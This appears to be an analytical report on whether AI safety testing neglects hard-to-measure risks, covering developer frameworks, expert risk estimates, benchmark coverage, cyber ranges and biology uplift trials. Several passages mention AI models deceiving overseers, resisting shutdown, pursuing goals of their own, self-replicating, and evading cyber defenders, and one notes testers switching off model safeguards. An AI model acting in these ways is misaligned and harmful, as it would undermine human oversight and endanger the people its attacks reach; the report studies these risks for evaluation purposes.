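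Anthropic has also kept a threshold even though it is very hard to measure. It would consider research dramatically accelerated if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold improvement. At double speed, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Anthropic would have to estimate this rate and then judge how much of the change came from automation rather than from more staff or computing power. It says that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

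Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a developer setting a threshold for a danger that is hard to measure. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model would reach the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. Google DeepMind set this threshold before it had a finished method for measuring the risk, and said it would keep working on ways to understand and measure it. Five months earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework.

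| Framework | Is measurability a condition? | Treatment of manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Yes | Left out, and handled by usage rules and investigations |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | No | Listed, but without risk tiers |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No | Not the subject of any of the four thresholds above |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No | Has its own threshold |
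| Meta, February 2025 | Partly: it must be possible to simulate a threat scenario | Left out |

Google DeepMind's threshold is a narrow exception. It concerns changes that happen over the course of people's interactions with a model, which researchers can study in a controlled experiment, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with political opinions. The threshold also requires a person who misuses the model, so it would not apply to an accurate, helpful assistant whose users gradually stopped checking what they read.

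## Does testing effort match where experts see the risk?

Testing effort only partly matches expert opinion. The 272 experts in one study ranked weapons and cyber attacks near the top of their list of dangers, and developers test heavily for both. The experts were almost as worried about AI concentrating power in a few hands, but the main counts of safety tests have no category for that danger. The size of the mismatch is unclear because those counts leave out most of the specialised tests that developers use for dangerous capabilities.

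### Where 272 experts see the risk

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and can then revise their estimates. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with specialists from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Most worked in universities or other research organisations, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company.

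The experts rated the severity of only those risks they knew about, out of a list of 24. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they gave a probability to each of five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or something comparable that is harder to count, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

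The experts made these estimates for two possible futures. In the first, "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new safeguards against AI risks. These are the average chances of catastrophe in that future for the five risks with the highest average severity:

- *Dangerous capabilities*, 21.5%: AI systems gain abilities such as deception, cyber attack, weapons design or copying themselves, and cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure.
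- *Weapons and cyber attacks*, 21.0%: people use AI to build or use weapons, including malware.
- *Power centralisation*, 18.0%: AI concentrates power and wealth among those who control it.
- *Competitive dynamics*, 16.6%: developers or states race one another and release unsafe systems.
- *False information*, 12.8%: AI systems unintentionally produce or spread falsehoods.

The differences within this group are small compared with the uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information, and all five intervals include 17% and 18%. The average severity scores are even closer, ranging from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

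These are also not the five risks most likely to cause a catastrophe. Experts gave AI misalignment, in which a system pursues goals that conflict with those of people, about a 17% chance of causing one. They considered that more likely than a catastrophe from false information, but rated misalignment lower on average severity.

### Why the ranking helps both sides

These experts rank weapons and cyber attacks near the top, which weakens the charge of measurability bias. A developer that followed their ranking and ignored ease of scoring would still test for both, so the field has not picked two minor dangers because they are easy to score.

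The experts' estimates also support the charge of measurability bias, because they are nearly as high for dangers that are hard to score. Their figure for power centralisation is 86% of their figure for weapons and cyber attacks. If testing followed these estimates alone, the two would receive similar attention. Anyone defending a large gap in testing would have to show that tests for weapons and cyber attacks are much more useful for their cost.

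That defence is easy to make for two of the five risks. Power centralisation depends on who owns AI systems and what the law lets the owners do, and competitive dynamics depend on how companies and states behave. No test of a model could detect either risk, so under the division-of-labour argument both are work for regulators and social scientists. Manipulation and false information are better tests of the charge, because a model's abilities contribute to them directly.

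The largest category, dangerous capabilities, cannot show whether testing effort matches expert concern, because it combines dangers that are easy to score, such as hacking and weapons design, with dangers that are hard to score, such as persuasion and political strategy. An expert who feared only hacking and one who feared only persuasion could both have given it 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the category also overlaps with weapons and cyber attacks.

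The percentages are not shares of the total risk. The five figures add up to almost 90%, and the experts gave each of the other 19 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe, so the total would be far above 100%. One disaster could count under several headings, and the percentages leave out harm that falls short of catastrophe.

The experts also did not rate how easily each risk could be reduced. The nearest evidence comes from the second future, in which governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe fell from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyber attacks, from 18% to 11% for power centralisation and from about 17% to 7% for competitive dynamics. They evidently thought the social risks could be reduced. But they were considering safeguards in general, so their estimates don't show whether a better test would help.

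### Almost 200,000 questions from general benchmarks

Coverage is just as hard to measure, because the result depends on which tests one counts. The largest count covers 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks, sorted by 13 capabilities and nine tendencies listed in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Experts labelled 597 questions by hand, and the AI model that agreed best with their labels then classified the whole set. A question could belong to more than one category.

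The researchers linked far more questions to three tendencies than to any others: 104,640 to hallucination (making things up), 56,249 to discriminatory bias and 36,258 to unreliable performance. Only 642 concerned manipulation, 31 offensive hacking and 17 chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

Versions of this analysis find the same pattern but give different percentages. Hallucination accounts for 53.7% of all the questions, while averaging its share within each of the six benchmarks gives 61.6%. The raw counts given here come from the version that reports 61.6%.

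Manipulation is hard to score and has 642 questions, while hacking and weapons are easier to score and have 48 between them. This is the opposite of the pattern the streetlight effect would produce, but it is weak evidence against it because the six benchmarks are general tests. Two of them supply 89% of the questions, and neither was designed to find dangerous capabilities. MMLU consists of academic and professional exam questions, and BBQ tests for social stereotypes.

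The count includes no dangerous capability suites, the tests that the argument about measurability bias mainly concerns. The published version of the WMDP benchmark has 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Adding just this benchmark would reverse the result, raising the total for hacking and weapons from 48 to about 3,700, nearly six times the total for manipulation.

Grouping the categories can also mislead. The researchers combined them to estimate coverage of the four main risks in the European code, and assigned 88.2% of all the questions to harmful manipulation and 0.8% to cyber attack. They reached the higher figure by counting hallucination and bias as parts of manipulation, but a wrong answer on a history exam is very weak evidence of whether a model can persuade a voter.

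The smallest counts are also the least certain. Only about one question in 6,000 concerned hacking, so the 597 that experts labelled probably included none. As a result, nobody knows how well the AI model recognises such questions. The researchers argue that the zeros would hold even with considerable error. This is plausible, since exams for students rarely ask about self-replication.

The count does support the narrower conclusion that a developer who published only these six benchmark scores would have shown almost nothing about hacking, weapons or loss of control. The researchers chose these benchmarks because developers often report them in public documents.

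### Forty benchmarks for AI agents

Coverage of the missing categories looks better in newer safety tests for AI agents, which can use tools and take actions. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, examined 40 of these benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, and rated their coverage of autonomy and control as moderate to high. This category includes self-replication, deception of overseers and resistance to shutdown, which had few or no questions in the general benchmarks.

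The rating overstates the depth of coverage. Only six of the 40 benchmarks mainly test for dangerous tendencies in the agent itself, such as scheming or resisting shutdown. Most of the others test how the agent responds to outside pressure, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page or a user's harmful request.

Programs applying fixed rules score 28 of the 40 benchmarks. Another seven use an AI judge, four combine methods and one relies on human-written marking criteria. We would expect this if researchers prefer clearly defined tasks, but it could also happen if they chose the dangers first and then looked for the cheapest way to measure them.

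Li and colleagues rate coverage of reliability as very low, and the streetlight effect does not explain this gap. Reliability includes whether an agent behaves consistently when a task changes slightly, which a tester could check by making small changes to an existing test and running it again. If ease of scoring alone determined which tests get built, researchers would probably have built more of these.

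The study cannot compare cyberattacks with manipulation because it groups hacking, weapons, fraud and disinformation into one category, direct misuse, which has moderate coverage. The ratings also started from one researcher's judgement. AI models then flagged doubtful entries for a person to recheck, which is weaker than having a second person rate everything independently.

We may also learn less from a large number of tests than it seems. Li and colleagues ran twelve AI models on four of the benchmarks and compared the resulting safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), which is consistent with chance. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks cover different risks, but a developer could look safe or unsafe depending on which one it chose.

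In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) calls cybersecurity testing "quite mature" and places the evaluation of harmful manipulation in its early stages. This fits the critics' prediction, although it is one specialist's assessment rather than a count of tests.

### What developers report about social harms

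If measurability drives coverage, developers should report most on the social harms that are easiest to measure. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check. They scored 186 reports that developers published with new models, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, and 3 meant enough detail for a reader to understand the result.

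Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. Part of this gap probably comes from how the researchers found the sources. They searched for outside work on each subject, so an outside paper on bias was almost certain to say a lot about bias. A developer's report has to cover a whole model.

One of ten people interviewed at organisations that build models described measurability bias directly, saying that sensitive content got more attention because people knew more about how to measure it, whereas the other subjects were "fairly nebulous and hard to measure". Reuel and colleagues likewise attribute the limited reporting on privacy and working conditions to a lack of reliable methods.

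Developers used to report environmental costs in some detail but now report much less, even though electricity use and carbon emissions have agreed units. The average reporting score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released in the third quarter of 2025. These averages cover only four and eleven models, respectively, but Reuel and colleagues found the same decline when they followed individual companies over time.

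Developers knew how to measure electricity use, but some obstacles are real. A company that rents computers may not know which data centre it is using or how clean the local power supply is. But one interviewee gave a simpler explanation, that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

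Difficulty of measurement may not explain every gap in testing. A developer that avoids a subject for commercial reasons can truthfully say that it is hard to measure, and an outsider who sees only the missing result cannot tell which reason mattered. The environmental figures help separate these reasons because they show coverage falling while measurement remained possible.

The study provides little evidence about the dangers at the centre of the debate, because it covers neither the most heavily tested dangerous capabilities nor the most diffuse harms. Reuel and colleagues excluded joint evaluation reports from organisations such as the UK AI Security Institute and METR, which deal with subjects such as biosecurity. They also excluded effects on society as a whole, such as changes in trust, inequality and the concentration of authority, because these depend on how people use a model.

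Research on AI ethics shows a similar concentration. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 academic papers and found that about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The rest covered seven other principles, including dignity and human autonomy. Most measures examined a model or its output, and only about a quarter examined how people interact with that output.

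The neglected principles are also the ones that most often require studying people. Every measure of dignity, solidarity or autonomy in the collection assessed how people interact with a system's output. This suggests that researchers avoid work that needs human participants, as the streetlight argument predicts. Trust is an exception, with 84 measures, nearly all of which involve people. Researchers will evidently do this kind of work when they have a familiar method, such as a questionnaire about how much people trust a system.

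### What developers fear and what goes wrong

Records of actual harm offer another way to judge coverage, without asking experts to predict the future. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected about 460,000 model cards in July 2024. Model cards are the documents in which developers describe their models on the website Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and most of those sections were copies or unfilled templates. From the rest, the team extracted 37,401 mentions of risks and compared them with 967 risks that researchers had identified in academic and industry frameworks, and with 869 incidents from a database of news reports.

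Developers wrote mainly about problems inside the model. Bias and toxic content made up 44% of their mentions, and technical failures and limitations another 37%. These problems do occur, accounting for 27% and 24% of recorded incidents, but developers gave them more attention than their share of incidents alone would warrant.

Developers paid much less attention to malicious use, which made up 4% of their mentions, 17% of researchers' risks and 22% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that human behaviour is hard to predict, especially for developers. A developer can see a model misclassify a sentence during testing, but learns about a scam only if somebody reports it. Developers' attention is plausibly following what is easy to observe here.

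The comparison has limited bearing on frontier developers. The model cards come from individuals as well as large companies, and many describe small changes to someone else's model. Developers can also mention a risk without testing for it. The cards show which risks developers think of when filling in a form, and a company with a dedicated safety team may divide its work among risks very differently.

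Someone who set testing priorities by counting incidents would also wrongly conclude that testers should almost stop testing for cyber attacks and weapons. Fraud and targeted manipulation made up 15% of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and influence another 7%. Together they account for nearly all the malicious use in the record, which leaves less than 2% for cyber attacks and weapons.

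A lack of past incidents doesn't show that a risk is small, because a rare catastrophe may leave no trace in the record until it happens. Suppose a danger has a 20% chance of causing a single disaster within five years. Those five years would probably pass without a disaster, yet the expected harm could still exceed that of thousands of small frauds.

Slow harms are underrepresented in the incident record for a different reason. Social, economic and environmental harms made up 18% of researchers' risks but only 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues point out that such harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so journalists are less likely to report them. The record therefore overrepresents harms with a date, a victim and an identifiable cause, and the low share of slow harms is not evidence that they are unimportant.

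The incident figures also stop in January 2025, so they exclude the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. That case makes it hard to argue that developers test hacking only because capture-the-flag challenges are convenient. But a single break-in is weak evidence about total harm, and it cannot show that cyber attacks deserve more testing than manipulation. If a model had shifted the opinions of a million people that month, journalists might have had no comparable event to report.

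### Risk and coverage side by side

The table below compares the experts' estimates with the available counts. "Empty" means the study has no matching category. The studies divide up risks differently, so the matches are approximate. "Over 5%" is a minimum that applies to all 24 risks in the Delphi study.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Questions in six general benchmarks | Coverage in 40 agent benchmarks | Share of recorded incidents |
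|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | About 700, mostly on manipulation | Moderate to high for autonomy and control | Empty |
| Weapons and cyber attacks | 21.0% | 48 | Moderate, as part of misuse | Under 2% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | Empty | Empty | Part of the 4% for social, economic and environmental harm |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 813 | Moderate | Under 1% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | Empty | Empty | Part of the same 4% |
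| False information | 12.8% | 104,640, on hallucination | Very low, as part of reliability | Part of the 13% for misinformation |
| Disinformation and influence | Over 5% | 642 | Moderate, as part of misuse | 7% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Over 5% | Empty | Empty | Part of the 2% for overreliance and loss of human agency |

Apart from one gap in the incident record, all the empty cells belong to power centralisation, competitive dynamics and overreliance. These risks depend heavily on how people and institutions behave, so the pattern fits the critics' prediction. The cells for the first two may be empty because a model test is the wrong tool. Overreliance is a better example of neglect, since researchers could give people a model and observe when they trust it too much.

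Even cells with many questions can be misleading. Most of the 813 questions on misalignment ask about ethical theories, which a model could explain perfectly while pursuing goals of its own. The large number for false information comes mainly from MMLU, and the researchers counted any wrong answer to its factual questions as a hallucination. In both cases, the many easily marked questions make testers seem to understand the danger better than they do.

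The table would be more useful with a column for dangerous capability suites, including the private tests that developers run before a release. None of the studies used for the table counted these suites. The column would have to record money or staff time as well as the number of questions, because one laboratory trial can cost more than thousands of exam questions. Without this column, the table can show that some dangers lack public tests, but not that developers spend too much on cyber attack and biology.

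### Problems with the yardstick

The experts' estimates may also have a measurability bias. Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants may have concentrated on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because it was easy to quantify. They also say that people may find it easier to imagine a security disaster reaching the catastrophic level than a gradual social change. If so, the study understates diffuse harms, and the mismatch between risk and coverage is larger than the table suggests.

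The five-year horizon probably has a similar effect. An attack on a power grid could happen at any time before 2030, while a slow loss of people's ability to check claims might do most of its damage in the 2030s or later. An expert could consider the second danger just as serious and still give it a low figure.

The severity scale distorts the comparison in more than one direction. It puts worldwide authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, although Saeri and colleagues suggest that a hundred million deaths might be a closer match. If so, the estimate for power centralisation refers to a much worse outcome than the same percentage does for many other risks. But the scale also treats a loss of $100 billion as equal to a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. This makes the catastrophic level easier to reach for risks that mainly cause financial losses, including some social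 and economic risks.

The overall level of the estimates is also doubtful. The participants were specialists in AI risk rather than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and some had volunteered. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists in a field often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. They describe their results as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". By that standard, an estimate of 20% would be consistent with a platform's forecast of 2%.

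The comparison with coverage depends only on the relative sizes of the estimates, so an error that affected every risk equally would not matter. A bigger problem is that different people rated different risks. 84 specialists rated weapons and cyber attacks and 80 rated power centralisation, with some people in both groups. A gap of three percentage points between the two risks could arise simply because one group was more pessimistic.

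A simpler question in the same study avoids some of these problems. All the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most, without using the severity scale. They most often chose weapons and cyber attacks (26.8%), followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with the loss of a shared sense of reality, in which personalised falsehoods leave people without common facts. Three of these top five concerns are about power or public knowledge, so on this measure the case for more work on them looks stronger.

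Of the examples that Saeri and colleagues give, overreliance has the largest gap between its rankings. This category, the closest to the slow loss of the ability to check claims, ranked 20th of the 24 risks by severity but eighth among the experts' main concerns. People who do not specialise in a risk may be more easily impressed by vivid stories about it, or the experts may have cared about something that the severity scale does not capture. Saeri and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right, and the two have opposite implications for how much testing the danger deserves.

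## Do tests in cyber and biology cover the steps that lead to harm?

Tests cover some of these steps, more in cyber than in biology. The first tests concentrated on what was easiest to score, which was exploiting a single software flaw in cyber and answering questions about viruses in biology. Testers have since built simulated company networks that a model must break into by itself, and researchers have watched novices attempt real laboratory work. These newer tests still leave out important steps, such as deceiving an employee, evading a security team or obtaining dangerous materials.

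### Where a hacking puzzle starts and stops

Security specialists often divide a cyber attack into seven stages, following a model from the defence company Lockheed Martin. The attacker studies the target, prepares tools, delivers them, exploits a weakness to get in, installs software to maintain access, controls the compromised machines remotely, and steals or destroys what they came for.

A capture-the-flag challenge mostly tests the fourth stage, exploitation, where a break-in either works or fails. The format is less suited to testing other stages. A model cannot show that it can stay hidden if nobody is trying to detect it, or that it can move between machines if there is only one. It also doesn't have to choose a target, because the challenge designer has already picked one.

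In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the stages of an attack that testers were missing. They began with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks, which Google's threat analysts had recorded. They chose seven common types of attack, including phishing and malware, and looked for the bottlenecks in each, meaning the stages that take an attacker a lot of time, money or skill. To find them, they used records of past breaches and asked experts to estimate how much each stage had required.

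Bottlenecks matter because AI changes an attack most when it greatly shortens a time-consuming stage. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours of skilled work, including 80 to find a flaw and 5 to write a malicious email. A model that halves the time needed to find the flaw saves 40 hours, while one that writes the email instantly saves only 5.

The team then gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges related to these bottlenecks. The model solved 11. Its success rate varied a lot by skill:

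| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information about the target | 11% |
| Exploiting weaknesses | 6% |

The model therefore did worst at exploitation, which had received much of the attention. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that cyber evaluations often overlooked reconnaissance, evasion and keeping access to a system, where AI showed significant potential.

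This is direct evidence of bias within a domain, but the sample is small. With only 50 challenges split between four skills, a few more successes could have changed the order. The team also suggests that the evasion challenges may have been easier for the model because they required fewer long, exact command sequences. An 11% success rate on reconnaissance is little cause for alarm, and the better argument for concern is that real attackers were already using AI for it.

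The team's own tests also leaned towards exploitation, which has eight entries in the list of representative techniques that the challenges cover. No other stage has more than five. None of the listed techniques involves deceiving a person, although phishing comes first among the seven types of attack and attackers in Google's records had used AI to make fraudulent business emails more persuasive. A program can check whether a model has found a flag, but testing whether an employee would have believed an email requires human participants.

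### Simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tried to cover more of an attack by building cyber ranges, simulated networks with many connected machines. In a February 2025 talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem explained that the institute had stopped relying on adapted public challenges because these lacked realism and complexity and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. AISI's own designs included several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools.

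Results from April 2026 show how much a model's performance can differ between the two formats. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on AISI's expert-level challenges. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The attack would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The model finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

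Small failure rates compound over a long sequence of steps. If a model had one try at each of 32 independent steps and a 96% chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the whole attack would be about 27% (0.96³² ≈ 0.27). A test of single steps would make such a model look almost perfect.

The Last Ones was a small, weakly defended network, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI published the results for three OpenAI models on 1 December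 2026.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Zero Energy required the models to find a way in that its builders had not intended. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. A puzzle with a planted weakness gives a model less opportunity to do this, because the designer has already chosen the way in.

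The conditions were still easier than those of a real attack. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

Testers have good reason to switch off safeguards when measuring what a model can do, since an attacker might find a way around them, but the result is then weak evidence of what the public version will do for an ordinary user. The setup error makes it uncertain how the models would have performed from the intended starting point. AISI could find out by correcting the error and repeating the test.

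The lack of a security team is a larger gap, and it isn't unique to Zero Energy. Earlier in 2026, AISI wrote that its ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and penalties for setting off alerts. Without such penalties, a model that triggers fifty alarms scores the same as one that triggers none. A year earlier, Rodriguez and colleagues had found that evasion was one of the neglected stages.

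AISI also wrote that its ranges start once the attacker has access to the network. They therefore leave out the earlier work of studying an organisation and getting in, which often means tricking an employee.

RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that cyber tests include active defenders. In RAND's experiments, one AI model also saved time and money by building on progress that a different model had already made in a system. Testers who restore a network to its original state before every attempt would miss this danger, even though companies sometimes repair their systems only partly after a break-in.

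A model that gets a perfect score on Zero Energy can still fail most challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The security company Irregular and OpenAI also tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that uses real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the 226 challenges, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Zero Energy, which took five months of work to build, can no longer show which of two strong models is better. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

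### Knowing about viruses and working with them

Early biology tests covered steps further from the harm than cyber tests did. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain from a person's intention and idea, through biological data, to a live agent and its release. Information is usually only an early stage. Nobody comes to harm until someone makes the agent and spreads it, which takes skill, equipment and materials. The paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

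One review covers four studies of whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. The first involved three small groups of students and found that the models could help them, but it had no comparison group using only the internet. A RAND study with 45 participants and an OpenAI study with 100 each had one, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model without stating the number of participants or whether the result was statistically significant.

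These studies measured information and planning. Peppin and colleagues knew of no empirical study that connected help with information to any later stage of the chain, and they urged researchers to analyse the whole chain.

They judged that the available evidence did not suggest an immediate risk, but that evidence came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Even then, a non-significant result from 45 people was weak evidence of safety. Their criticism of coverage still applies, because a planning exercise cannot show what someone could do in a laboratory, whichever model they use.

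More recent work finds that AI can help novices a great deal with computer-based biology questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly of novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was over 17% with AI and about 5% without it. On one virology test, the average score was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it.

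### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Laboratory work produced a very different result. Hong and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation Active Site, ran an eight-week trial with 153 novices from June to August 2025. Few of the novices completed the core sequence of virus-making tasks, and AI made no significant difference.

In a companion study, biology experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. They overestimated both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

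The trial did find signs of a smaller benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

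After the trial ended, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A pass-or-fail score for the whole sequence would have hidden this pattern, because most of the novices who got further with AI still did not finish.

Participants could get step-by-step instructions for growing cells from AI models, but the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Many benchmark questions don't test for this problem because experts write them in precise technical language.

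The trial also changed the researchers' view of which steps are difficult. They had expected growing cells to be hard because people normally learn it from an experienced colleague, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected. If specialists cannot predict which step will stop a novice, testers who examine only one step may pick the wrong one.

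### What the null result does and does not show

The trial is good evidence that the AI models of mid-2025 did not turn large numbers of novices into competent laboratory workers. The researchers had turned off the models' safety filters, so refusals are an unlikely explanation. A fivefold improvement is also implausible for these participants and models, because the upper end of the trial's confidence interval for the core sequence was 2.62. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* gives a fivefold improvement as an example of the smallest effect that a safety trial might need to detect.

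A smaller but still worrying effect remains possible. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends that trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the effect of concern, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Hong and colleagues' trial had only about a 73% chance of detecting even a tripling of the odds. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* also recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers state in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data exclude anything larger. A result that is not statistically significant does not, on its own, exclude those larger effects.

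The trial is even weaker evidence about current models. Its participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through. In cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next model solved it in every completed run. Results in biology may change less abruptly, because a better model cannot supply the manual skill a novice lacks, but it could correct the wrong DNA sequences that held people back in 2025. Users may also get better at using AI. Participants had just four hours of training in how to use it, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image.

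The trial also doesn't cover people with some laboratory training, who could judge a model's advice better than a novice. It left out the early steps of obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants worked on separate tasks instead of carrying one project through to the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that a frontier model could do.

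The easily scored on-screen tests produced more alarming results than the laboratory tests, which complicates the usual streetlight argument. A developer that relied only on question scores would probably have overestimated how much its models helped novices in mid-2025. Measurability bias can therefore cause false alarms as well as false reassurance.

### Asking a model what it would do

Asking a model about itself is another easy way to test it. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a doctoral candidate in philosophy, criticises tests that describe a hypothetical situation and ask a model how it would behave or what it values. These tests usually examine a model that can only produce text, but much of the danger comes from agents, which can also act.

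Suppose a tester asks a model whether it would use a stolen password to finish a task, and the model says no. As an agent, the same model might find a password in a file ten hours into a task, with nobody asking whether it should use it. The agent has different information, more possible actions and an environment that responds to them. According to the talk, these differences make a model's answers unlikely to represent an agent's behaviour. The questionnaire method also assumes that a model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately.

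This criticism applies mainly to tests of what a model *tends* to do. Cyber tests of what a model *can* do largely avoid it, because even a simple capture-the-flag challenge lets the model run commands and see the results. The criticism applies more to knowledge tests in biology, which, like tests of tendencies, give a bare model a set of questions. However, the biology questions have right answers and do not ask the model to describe itself.

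Testing a model without tools could also make it look less capable than it would be in use. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in tasks such as sequence analysis. Scores on test questions may therefore overstate how much a model helps an untrained person and understate what it could do with specialised tools.

The argument against questionnaires is conceptual, and testers could check it by describing a situation to a model and then placing an agent based on the same model in that situation. A questionnaire would be a useful first screen if the model's answers reliably predicted the agent's actions. Otherwise, a developer could ask thousands of questions and learn little about its agents.

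### Cheap tests first, realistic tests later

Testers in both domains started with the formats that took the fewest resources. Cyber tests moved from single puzzles to networks with a planted attack route, and then to a network with no planted route. Biology tests moved from exam questions and written plans to laboratory work. Measurability bias would produce this order, but so would a sensible policy of screening with the least demanding tests first and moving to harder ones when they become more useful.

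The timing at AISI favours the second explanation. Ghanem described the institute's move to simulated networks in February 2025, and no model completed any of its expert-level challenges until that April. The institute was therefore already building more realistic tests while its hardest puzzles could still measure further progress. Testers who cared only about ease of scoring would have had little reason to build them.

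The laboratory trial is also evidence against the view that testers always prefer cheap tests. It was slow and expensive, and running a program could not have produced its result. One of its two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, so developers indirectly helped to pay for it. Still, it is a single trial of models that are now more than a year old. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* finds that existing uplift studies, including those by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, have small samples, missing comparison groups and inconsistent methods.

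A weaker form of the bias is more plausible. In cyber, testers have made tests more realistic while keeping automatic scoring. In a procurement notice on Stotles, a website that tracks public contracts, AISI asked suppliers for realistic company networks. Each task had to come with an automated grader and a solution proving the task was possible.

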